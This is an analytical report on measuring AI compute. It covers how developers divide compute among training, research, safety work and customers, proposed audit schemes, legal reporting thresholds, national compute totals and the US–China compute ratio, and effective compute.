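In this invented case, generation takes 70% of the chip time. If the developer throws away half the attempts, for example because a problem was so easy that every attempt succeeded, generation's share rises to 82%. Developers rarely publish the figures an outsider would need to estimate this compute. An estimate from the model's side requires the number of attempts, their length and how many the developer kept, while an estimate from the hardware requires a separate utilisation rate for each stage.

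Even a developer with complete records has to decide which compute to count toward a model, because training one model can involve others. Many small models learn by imitating a larger "teacher" model, a method known as distillation. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models this way. Other models learn from text that another model generated. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft used the stronger GPT-4o to generate such text for phi-4, which took compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget. Developers also train reward models solely to score another model's attempts.

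Suppose training a teacher model took 10²⁶ FLOP and training each of its three students took 10²⁵. The company used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all. If it includes the teacher's compute in each student's figure, the four models' figures add up to 4.3 × 10²⁶. If it leaves the teacher's compute out, each student appears to have needed only a tenth of what the teacher did, although it could not have learned as much without the teacher. A company's total compute budget doesn't have this problem, because each chip-hour is counted only once.

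### Research and customers

OpenAI's compute budget has shifted towards customers. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (You, 2025) estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $2 billion on inference. For 2025, Epoch AI found that the two were about equal. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on compute that year, which would put each at roughly $8 billion. Inference spending would then have quadrupled since 2024, while research spending grew by about 60%.

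By contrast, Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus. A developer's split can also change a lot in a year, and it is a poor guide to how other developers divide their compute.

Most of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to experiments and models it never released. A rough calculation makes this plausible. At $2.30 per H100-hour, a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $180 million at 35% utilisation and $430 million at 15%. That is between 4% and 9% of the research budget, so OpenAI would have needed at least 11 runs of that size to spend it all. It released only a handful of major models that year, and some of them were small.

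Whether a run counts as a final run or an experiment depends partly on what happens afterward, though. A company may train a large model that it intends to release, then drop it because the results are disappointing. A run late in the year may also produce a model that is released the next year. Both runs count as research compute in the year they take place, but neither adds to that year's released models.

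In these accounts, "inference" means serving customers. The technical meaning is broader and includes generating attempts for reinforcement learning, which uses the same sort of calculation as answering a customer. An analyst who measured only the type of calculation would therefore find more inference than the company's accounts show. To separate research from customer service, the analyst would also need to know what each job was for.

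Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If the even split in dollars also applied to chips, OpenAI's research used 5% to 7.5% of the world total.

### What Anthropic has published

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of how it allocated compute. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only the research and development that AI carried out.

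If both percentages use the same definition of safety research, AI-run work used at most half of the research compute that week. Of every 100 units of research compute, 6 went to safety. Safety made up 12% of the compute for AI-run work, so 50 units of AI-run work would account for all 6.

Anthropic considers the 6% conservative because the figure excludes projects that improve both safety and capabilities. It also excludes the classifiers that screen conversations for misuse, which run on a separate pool of compute. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the 6% doesn't measure safety's share of staff or effort.

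Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion by You's count, or about $770 million a week. If two thirds of that went to research and development, the 6% of research and development compute used for safety research came to very roughly $30 million in a week.

How a company divides its compute in a single week may not be typical. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, including 40 for a large training run and 6 for safety research. When the run ends, the company moves those 40 units to serving customers. Safety research still uses 6 units, but its share of research compute rises from 6% to 10% because the total has fallen to 60. Regular measurements would show such jumps, especially if the company published the totals along with the percentages.

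In its announcement, Anthropic justified tracking compute by calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). So far the figures come only from Anthropic, which describes them as a prototype and says that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent checks. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

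*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) had already proposed a broader version of this measurement. It includes the distribution of compute among the metrics that could show how far AI has taken over AI research. AI systems need chips to do research, so as they do more of it, a company would probably spend a larger share of its compute on running models internally.

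That share could also rise because the company was doing more reinforcement learning, so a rise doesn't prove automation. Chan and colleagues recommend combining it with other metrics, such as the number of human researchers and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. They consider all three relatively straightforward for companies to track. Outsiders can only roughly estimate the compute share from public sources, and the paper cites You's estimate for OpenAI as an example.

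### Keeping accounts that an auditor can check

Companies could publish much more than one percentage if they recorded every job on their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such records might work. The paper proposes that AI companies slow down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and the records would let others check that a company had done so. The method would be just as useful for simply measuring where compute goes.

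The company would first log each job's chip type, chip-hours and the time it ran. For a research job, the log would also name the person responsible and identify the code and data. For a customer's request, it would record the customer's account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later used the conversation for training. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no transcript, so an auditor could check how much compute their requests used but not what the model did with it.

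Next, the company would convert the chip-hours into a common unit and add them up by purpose. The jobs and hours in this example are invented, but the weights are the chips' rounded H100e values.

| Job | Category | Chip | Chip-hours | Weight | H100e-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Capabilities research | GB200 | 100,000 | 2.5 | 250,000 |
| Coding agents for its researchers | Capabilities research | TPUv7 | 20,000 | 2.3 | 46,000 |
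| Answering customers | Serving customers | Trainium2 | 200,000 | 0.66 | 132,000 |
| Screening for misuse | Safeguards | H100 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Studying how to oversee AI agents | Other research | H100 | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Spare chips and repairs | Idle | H100 | 22,000 | 1 | 22,000 |
| Total | | | 392,000 | | 500,000 |

Capabilities research takes 59% of the weighted total but only 31% of the chip-hours. Serving customers takes 26% of the weighted total, but without the weights it would look like the company's main use of compute, at 51%.

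A company's published shares also depend on how it weights different chips. Newer chips outperform older ones by much more in running agents than in peak arithmetic, so a company that switched from H100e to weights based on inference could change its shares without moving any jobs. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to include the conversion rates.

Weighted chip-hours measure the capacity a company sets aside for each purpose, not the FLOP its chips perform. This makes the accounts easier to keep, because nobody has to measure the utilisation of every job. But it gives jobs with low utilisation a larger share of the accounts than of the FLOP. If chips run at 10% utilisation when serving customers and 35% when training, an H100 that serves customers for an hour adds as much to the accounts as one that trains for an hour, although it does less than a third of the arithmetic.

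Idle time needs its own category. Operators keep spare chips ready in case others fail, and newly installed racks may sit unused for a while. If the company spread these idle hours over the other categories, a delay in starting up a new building would look like more research or customer use.

Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical disclosure in which a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 19% for serving customers, 2% for customer conversations that it later uses for training, and 4% for misuse classifiers, with 7% idle. Other research is therefore 4 of the 68 percentage points used for research, or about 6%, the same share that Anthropic published for safety. Anthropic's single figure leaves out customers, classifiers and idle chips, so a full disclosure like this one would put it in context.

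They suggest that companies publish such a breakdown every two weeks and have an outside auditor verify it. Each disclosure would also describe a sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research. The company would choose these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

A sample of 30 can reveal large errors but often misses small ones. If 10% of the compute in this group really belonged to capabilities research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 2%, the chance is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Even if a mislabelled project is drawn, the reader has to recognise it from its description.

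Larsen and Dean (2026) write in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that they published the proposal quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". Any system of this kind is open to misreporting, so Larsen and Dean recommend publishing the accounts where false statements carry legal penalties.

### Jobs that fit more than one category

When a company's researchers use its own models, the chips run inference, but the purpose may be research. Suppose an engineer has a coding agent set up an experiment, and the agent uses 50 H100e-hours while the experiment uses 5,000. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log would link the agent to the experiment it launched, so the company could assign both to capabilities research. If the agent repaired the billing system instead, the company would assign its hours to another category. A session in which the agent did both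 would be harder to classify.

These cases matter more as agents do more of the work. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic estimated this by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, grouping them and having Claude judge how much of each kind of task AI did. The figure is a share of tasks, which could differ widely from the share of compute, since one large training run can use more compute than thousands of coding sessions.

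Some research also serves both safety and capabilities. A team studying why a model cheats on its tests may find a way to make the model more honest, and the same discovery may make it better at programming. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research. Anthropic similarly leaves mixed work out of its safety figure.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue for this rule. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to avoid a limit, so they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave out work that speeds up AI progress. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because they think companies should be able to spend their remaining compute on safety, and because serving customers spreads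 access to AI and knowledge of what it can do. They think it is unimportant how a company classifies activities that use very little compute.

Anthropic's rule of counting all mixed work as capabilities research makes sense for setting a limit, but it understates how much work helps safety. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 6 go purely to safety, 10 to mixed projects and 84 purely to capabilities. The safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, but a company that counted mixed projects as safety research would report 16% for the same work. Until companies agree on a rule, a difference of that size between two of them is weak evidence that their priorities differ.

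It can also be unclear which compute counts as serving customers. An engineer who makes a model run faster lowers the cost of both answering customers and generating attempts for reinforcement learning. A company may also decide to train on a customer's conversation months after it took place, so it might have to revise accounts it has already published.

### What developers must report by law

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on training compute, but they apply to individual models rather than to a company's total compute. Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation of the computing resources used to train it (such as the number of FLOP) and the training time. Some open-source models are exempt.

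Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes stricter duties on its developer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. By the first formula, Llama 3.1 405B is well over the threshold and DeepSeek-V3's pre-training is well under it. DeepSeek-V3 would also be over if the rules counted all the parameters of a sparse model.

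The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers count operations from either the model's design or its hardware use. Developers may report any estimate they believe is accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, could therefore have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Rules also differ in which compute they count. According to Epoch AI, the AI Act includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, but a 2023 executive order by US President Joe Biden did not. That order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government until President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Such rules typically exclude the compute used to train a teacher model, so a developer could stay below a threshold by training a small student model from a very large teacher.

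California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish information about their safety practices and new models, but they don't have to publish how many FLOP they used.

These thresholds are meant to identify models for closer inspection. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a measure of risk to determine which precautions a developer should take. Regulators can use it to decide which developers must notify them and which models need more scrutiny, and then rely on tests of the model itself. For this, they only need to know whether a model exceeds the threshold, which helps explain why the law requires so little detail.

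Few people see even the figures that developers report. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the technical documentation, but they must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to certain information about it, but not to its training compute. The public gets a summary of the training data, which gives the data's size only in broad bands. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, which would show that a model probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but not how much more.

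None of these rules requires a developer to report its total compute or how much of it went to experiments, safety research or customers. A developer could therefore comply with the AI Act while reporting only a small part of the compute it used. If OpenAI's 2024 budget is typical, the developer would leave most of its research compute unreported.

Companies can also withhold such information from readers after showing it to outside experts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

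Chan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies would tell governments in confidence how they distribute their compute, and governments might publish only totals for the whole industry. This would give companies limited protection because there are so few of them. If five developers reported, each could subtract its own figures from the totals to get the combined figures for the other four. If one of those four was much larger than the rest, the combined figures would be close to that company's own.

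## Counting a country's compute

Before a government can count its country's AI compute, it has to decide which chips belong to the country. Companies build data centres wherever they can get land, power and permits, and many rent their chips to customers abroad. A chip, its owner and its user can therefore be in three different countries.

### Three national totals

The compute on a country's soil is all the AI compute inside its borders, whoever owns it. A country's owned compute is what its companies and public bodies have bought, wherever the chips are. Its used compute is what its people and firms can use, including chips they rent abroad.

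Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 50,000 H100e and rents 30,000 to a Chinese AI developer, 15,000 to an American one and 5,000 to Malaysian firms.

| National total (H100e) | Malaysia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its soil | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Owned by its companies | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Used by its people and firms | 5,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

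Each row adds up to 50,000 H100e, so each row counts every chip once. Combining figures from different rows causes double counting. For example, adding Malaysia's figure from the first row, the American figure from the second and China's from the third gives 130,000 H100e for a building that holds 50,000.

A planner at Malaysia's electricity grid needs to know the total compute located in Malaysia, because data centers draw power there no matter who rents the chips. An investor would rather know who owns the chips and collects the rent. The compute a country's firms use is the best guide to how much AI they can develop and run, but it is the hardest figure to find because rental contracts are private.

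For the United States, rough figures exist for two of the three totals, location and ownership, but not for use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart estimate that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is on American soil. The American share by ownership is higher. The five hyperscalers, all American, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and CoreWeave and xAI held roughly another 7%, for a total of about 78% before counting smaller American owners.

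It also isn't always obvious who the user is. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Suppose an American cloud company runs a Chinese model in Brazil for a Brazilian bank. The bank is using the chips, so they count toward the compute Brazil uses. The Chinese developer gains a customer for its model but can't use those chips to train the next one.

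### The OECD's blueprint

In its 2023 blueprint, the OECD defines national AI compute capacity as all the resources that can support AI development and use towards a country's policy goals. Taken literally, this definition is broader than any of the three totals, because a country's firms can use any chip that a foreign cloud company will rent to them.

The OECD lets governments decide what counts as "domestic", including whether to count compute that a foreign company owns and operates, and whether to count compute in another country. If every government excluded both, no country would count the data centre in Malaysia. Malaysia would leave it out because the owner is American, and the United States would leave it out because it is in Malaysia.

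Another obstacle is that countries often pay for supercomputers together, and the blueprint has no rule for dividing them up. If five countries fund one machine equally, counting by location assigns all of it to the host, while counting by funding assigns each country a fifth. Cloud services raise the same difficulty, because a company that buys computing from a provider in its own country may be using servers in another.

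Many computers also do both AI and other work. The OECD cites a Google study that found machine learning used less than 15% of the company's energy from 2019 to 2021. A large cloud provider estimated that its business customers spent 7% to 10% of their computing budgets on AI, split about evenly between training and inference. Around 40% of that AI spending went on machines without GPUs or similar chips, which a count of AI chips alone would have missed. Counting all the computers these customers rented would have overstated their AI compute at least tenfold. These figures predate the boom in generative AI, and the large data centres that companies now build for AI chips are much easier to classify.

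The OECD suggests counting a country's AI systems by class, such as "leadership-class" machines and smaller "centre-class" ones, instead of adding up their measured speeds. It warns that the available speed tests are too narrow to produce a national total. A total can also mislead because a single job can't normally run across several supercomputers, so ten small machines aren't equivalent to one that is ten times as fast. Counting by class is less precise but easier for policymakers to use.

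The number of systems in each class matters because countries want compute for different purposes. The OECD distinguishes between "scaling up", or building a few large systems for the most demanding models, and "scaling out", or giving many people access to smaller ones. Thailand and Indonesia have scaled out, with government support for small AI clusters at several universities. A country with 100 clusters of 100 chips has as many chips as a country with a single cluster of 10,000, but only the second could train a large model quickly.

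The blueprint is mainly a planning guide for governments. Besides capacity, it covers whether they have the skilled people to use their compute and whether their supply is secure and sustainable. The skilled people are hard to count because the international classification of occupations doesn't separate specialists in AI compute from other software and hardware workers. The blueprint also covers how much compute a country will need, which requires a different kind of evidence.

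In 2022, the OECD's expert group surveyed people with knowledge of AI compute and received 118 complete responses. Of these, 27% said they measured their AI compute capacity, 22% used some metrics but not regularly, 31% did not measure it, and 20% didn't know. The difference between the group that measured capacity and the group that didn't is only about five people. The answers concern the respondents' own organisations, so they don't show how many governments measure national capacity.

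The survey results show why a government would struggle to build a national total from questionnaires. Even among people who knew enough about AI compute to answer the survey, only about a quarter could have supplied a regular measurement. Other organisations probably do worse. Asking about spending instead wouldn't solve the problem, since 37% of respondents didn't know what share of their organisation's costs went on AI compute. More than half had trouble getting enough compute, and cost was the barrier they named most often.

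### Counting cloud regions

The OECD later developed a way to measure the AI compute that public cloud companies offer in each country without using questionnaires. Anyone with an account can rent this compute, including small firms, universities and public agencies. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* summarises the working paper on this method, which was written with researchers from Oxford University Innovation.

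The researchers count cloud regions, which are local groups of data centres through which a provider sells its services. They check the provider's website or the menus that customers see, record which types of AI chip each region offers, and add up the results by country. The method covers nine providers that together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services.

A smaller pilot study in 2023 found 187 cloud regions from six providers in 39 economies, with 101 of the regions in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD countries had at least one region with chips suitable for training advanced models, and another four had only chips suited to running models. The remaining 21 of the OECD's 38 members had no public cloud AI compute from these providers.

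The method's main weakness is that it shows which chips are present but not how many. A region with 500 H100s gets the same result as one with 50,000. If a provider put a few H100s in a country that had none, the method would count that country as having training compute, although nobody could train a leading model there. Adding 100,000 more H100s in Virginia would not change the result for the United States.

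The method also leaves out government machines and private clusters. Colossus 1, for example, was one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the United States when xAI kept it for its own use, but a count of public cloud regions would have missed it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) treats public supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions as separate forms of compute because each gives different people access. It lists known facilities in each country but doesn't present them as national totals, because public sources rarely include a complete inventory of private clusters.

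If a country has no AI chips on the list, its firms would have to send data abroad to use the largest cloud providers' AI chips, which adds delay and puts the work under another country's laws. They can still rent as much as they can afford, so the country could use a lot of compute.

### The Top500 as a national proxy

The Top500 has used the same basic test since 1993, which gives it a longer history than any count of AI chips. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) uses it to compare countries from 1995 to 2024 and finds that supercomputing capacity was concentrated in a handful of them. Countries with more capacity over the period also produced more breakthrough papers that combined AI with supercomputing. Larger and richer countries tend to have more of both, so this correlation doesn't show that the machines caused the breakthroughs.

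Top500 results depend heavily on whether researchers count machines or add up their speeds. In November 2022, China had 162 machines on the list and the United States had 127. But the OECD found that the American machines had 44% of the list's combined speed, compared with 13% for Japan's and 11% for China's. The average American machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one.

Neither figure is much use for measuring AI compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of about 6.7 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, the kind used in the Top500 test. That is more than twice the theoretical peak of LineShine, the Chinese machine that led the list in November 2026. AI developers run even larger clusters, but most don't submit them to the Top500 because they have little reason to interrupt paid work for a test unrelated to what their customers need.

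Lists of AI supercomputers are more relevant. Bianchini and colleagues report that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025 and China about 15%. These percentages match the list by Pilz and colleagues, which covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI capacity. The percentages are therefore shares of the machines the researchers could find. China's measured share depends on how much its companies publish, so its true share could be higher or lower.

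### The American lead over China

In late 2026, writers on AI policy gave higher ratios. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published on 12 November, that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China. He gave no unit, source or definition for the figure. Two weeks earlier, Parrack (2026) had put the American advantage at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought.

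Parrack uses the ratio to argue that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. For that argument, the ratio should compare how much compute each country uses, because a Chinese company can run AI workers on rented chips in Malaysia as well as on its own chips in Shanghai. A ratio of the compute on each country's soil would overstate the American advantage if Chinese firms rented a lot of compute abroad.

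Parrack also argues that if China put half its compute into research, American developers could match that and the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left over for other uses. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, the calculation is:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

This works if the United States matches China's research compute once. If five American developers each matched it, they would use 2.5 units in total and the ratio would be 13 to one. Parrack puts the leading American developer's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. The national ratio is much higher partly because it includes all the compute that the leading developers don't use.

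The difference between the ratios of seven and nine is small as a share of the world's compute. The world had about 32 million H100e in mid-2026, by the estimates given earlier. If 72% of that was in the United States, the country had 23 million. China would then have had 2.6 million at a ratio of nine to one, or 3.3 million at seven to one. The difference is about 700,000 H100e, which is 2% of the world total.

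Much higher ratios usually compare production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 2026 figure is a ratio of 25 to one. But that isn't the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, because Nvidia sells its chips worldwide, and China has other suppliers and a stock of chips from earlier years.

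CFR meant its figures as an upper limit for Huawei. It assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, which it called double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis projected about the same number. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) gives 300,000 for 2025 and a projected 600,000 for 2026. If those figures are right and the mix of chips is the same, Huawei's output would be about 2% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 1% in 2026.

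### China's official figures

Unlike most governments, China publishes a national total. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted 2,185 exaFLOPS of "intelligent computing" at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). China's planning commission reported over 2,450 exaFLOPS at the end of July. In September the ministry set a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS for 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

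To convert such a figure into a number of chips, an analyst has to know the precision of the arithmetic. The operator of ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer in Japan, states the precision. Prabhakar and colleagues list the machine as having 6,128 Nvidia H200s and a peak of 6.22 exaFLOPS at 16 bits. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 6.22 exaFLOPS should take about 6,290 H200s, which is within 3% of the actual number. Someone who assumed the figure was for 8-bit arithmetic would expect only 3,140 chips.

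The same choice changes the meaning of China's target:

at 8 bits: (9,800 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) = 5.0 million H100e

at 16 bits: (9,800 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (989 × 10¹²) = 9.9 million H100e

The second result would be lower if many of China's chips did not support 8-bit arithmetic, because the H100e formula would count them at their 16-bit speed.

The total for June 2026 is 1.1 million H100e on the 8-bit reading and 2.2 million on the 16-bit reading. If the United States had 23 million H100e, its lead would be 21 to one at 8 bits and about ten to one at 16. The 16-bit reading is much closer to the published ratios of seven and nine. This is only a weak reason to prefer it, because those ratios may depend on a similar guess about China.

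To reach the target of 9,800 exaFLOPS by the end of 2030, China would need to increase its total by about 40% a year from June 2026, much less than the 177% increase in the year before that. The ministry's plan includes about $532 billion of investment in information infrastructure, according to Hart, but this covers more than AI chips.

China's official total grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's grew 2.6-fold. These figures don't support Wang's claim that the gap in compute between the two countries continues to widen. But part of China's growth may come from better counting. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports the ministry's announcement that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. If officials added data centres that they had previously missed, the total would have risen faster than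 the number of chips.

A national total of this kind measures compute located in China, so it shouldn't include what Chinese companies rent abroad. It is less clear whether it includes smuggled chips. Owners may not want to report them, but officials who measure a data centre's total capacity could count the chips without asking where they came from.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. It began allowing licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, but these sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026, according to Hart. Chinese regulators had reportedly discouraged companies from buying the chip. Recent legal imports have therefore added little to China's total compute.

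Smuggling could have added more, but the evidence for its size is poor. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, asserts that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips are in Chinese hands, but doesn't explain how the figure was estimated. That sum would buy 400,000 Hopper chips at $25,000 each, or 240,000 to 300,000 Blackwell chips (about 600,000 to 760,000 H100e) at the prices Epoch AI assumes. If the $10 billion includes servers or the smugglers' profits, there are fewer chips.

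A chip smuggled into China is located there and has a Chinese owner and user, so it belongs in all three of China's totals. But a count based on sales would assign it to the original buyer's country. If a company in Singapore bought 10,000 chips and secretly sent them to China, analysts who relied on Nvidia's accounts would probably count 10,000 too many chips for Singapore and 10,000 too few for China, though the world total would still be right.

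### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

Chinese companies could legally rent foreign chips in most cases, and the American government didn't know how much they rented. In August 2026, one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese AI firms rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

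By November, Chinese companies were trying to reserve more foreign capacity because they expected the United States to restrict it. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the Reuters story relied on three unnamed people, who said that one major Chinese cloud company had discussed whether to secure capacity overseas and that smaller AI developers were considering Southeast Asia. These accounts don't include a number of chips, but they mean that the amount of compute China was using could have changed quickly in the weeks when Wang and Parrack published their ratios.

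The US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced the restriction a few days before it came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on American chips.

Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. This is also a workable test for totalling the compute a country uses, since it determines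 which country a multinational's compute counts towards.

The rule treats compute as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8 bits, the calculation is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the H100 is half as fast, but each operation has twice as many bits, so speed multiplied by bits is almost the same. The threshold of 12 million therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s at either precision. China's official figures would be easier to interpret in a unit like this.

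About a megawatt of power is enough to run 760 H100s, including cooling and other equipment. The Chinese developer in the Malaysian example rents 40 times as much. If the arrangement existed before the rule, the data centre would have to get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Malaysia is also one of five countries that now need licences for the chips themselves, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying American companies are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

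These applications and reports could give American officials their first systematic record of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad and how many chips go to the five countries. The record would still have gaps, because the rule adds up a customer's compute across data centres only if the data centres are linked and share work. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s at each of several separate sites without reaching the threshold. Officials may also keep the figures confidential.

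If data centres turn Chinese customers away instead of applying, the compute China uses will fall, but the compute located in China and the compute it owns will stay the same. An analyst who tracked only those last two totals would miss the rule's main effect.

### Whether the ratios conflict

The next table shows how much the American lead depends on which chips an analyst counts as China's. It keeps the American figure at 23 million H100e. The figure for smuggled chips is the $10 billion claim converted at Blackwell prices, and the figure for rented chips is invented.

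| What counts toward China's total | China (H100e) | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Official total for June 2026, read as 8-bit | 1.1 million | 21 to 1 |
| The same total, read as 16-bit | 2.2 million | 10 to 1 |
| The 16-bit total plus 700,000 smuggled | 2.9 million | 8 to 1 |
| The 16-bit total plus 700,000 smuggled and 400,000 rented abroad | 3.3 million | 7 to 1 |

Adding smuggled chips is correct only if the official total leaves them out. Adding rented chips makes China's figure a measure of the compute it uses, so the American figure should be adjusted to match. American companies use chips in other countries, and foreign companies use chips in the United States, but nobody has published the net difference. If American companies used 78% of the world's compute, the same as the minimum share they own, the American figure would be 25 million and the last ratio would be 7.6 to one.

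Wang's ratio of seven to one and Parrack's ratio of nine to one could therefore both be right if they use different definitions. They could also be estimates of the same quantity, since an error of a quarter in China's total would explain the difference, and estimates of Huawei's output alone differ by more than that. Neither ratio is precise enough to show whether the American lead grew or shrank during 2026.

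Knowing whether China's official total is measured at 8-bit or 16-bit precision would help most. The difference is 1.1 million H100e, more than all $10 billion of allegedly smuggled chips would add.

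## How much of AI progress is due to compute

A company with twice as much compute as its rival won't necessarily have better models, because the rival may train its models more efficiently. Since the early 2010s, developers have used more and more compute for training, and they have also found methods that need less of it. To compare the two effects, researchers use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, each FLOP spent with that method counts double. Growth then has two factors:

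growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute here usually means the training compute of one model, not a company's whole fleet.

### A worked example

Suppose that in one year the training compute of the best models grew 4-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 6-fold. Effective compute then grew 24-fold. Researchers usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, because each doubling of effective compute tends to add a similar amount of capability:

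compute's share = ln 4 ÷ ln 24 = 1.39 ÷ 3.18 = 44%

Now suppose that outsiders had misjudged the growth in compute, and it only doubled. The models are as good as they were before, so effective compute still grew 24-fold, and efficiency must have grown 12-fold:

compute's share = ln 2 ÷ ln 24 = 0.69 ÷ 3.18 = 22%

Analysts usually can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they take the total improvement in AI, subtract the part they attribute to compute, and call the rest efficiency. If they overestimate how much compute has grown, they will therefore underestimate how much efficiency has contributed, and vice versa. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for extra labour and machinery.

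Outsiders who overestimate training compute by the same factor every year still get its growth rate right. But if their estimates were correct in 2024 and twice the true value in 2026, compute that appeared to grow 16-fold over the two years, or 4-fold a year, really grew 8-fold, or 2.8-fold a year. Compute's share of AI progress would then be 33% rather than 44%.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

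The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of predicting text. A model's average error on such a test is its loss, and a lower loss is better. Ho and colleagues started from an equation that relates the loss *L* to the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

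*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵝ

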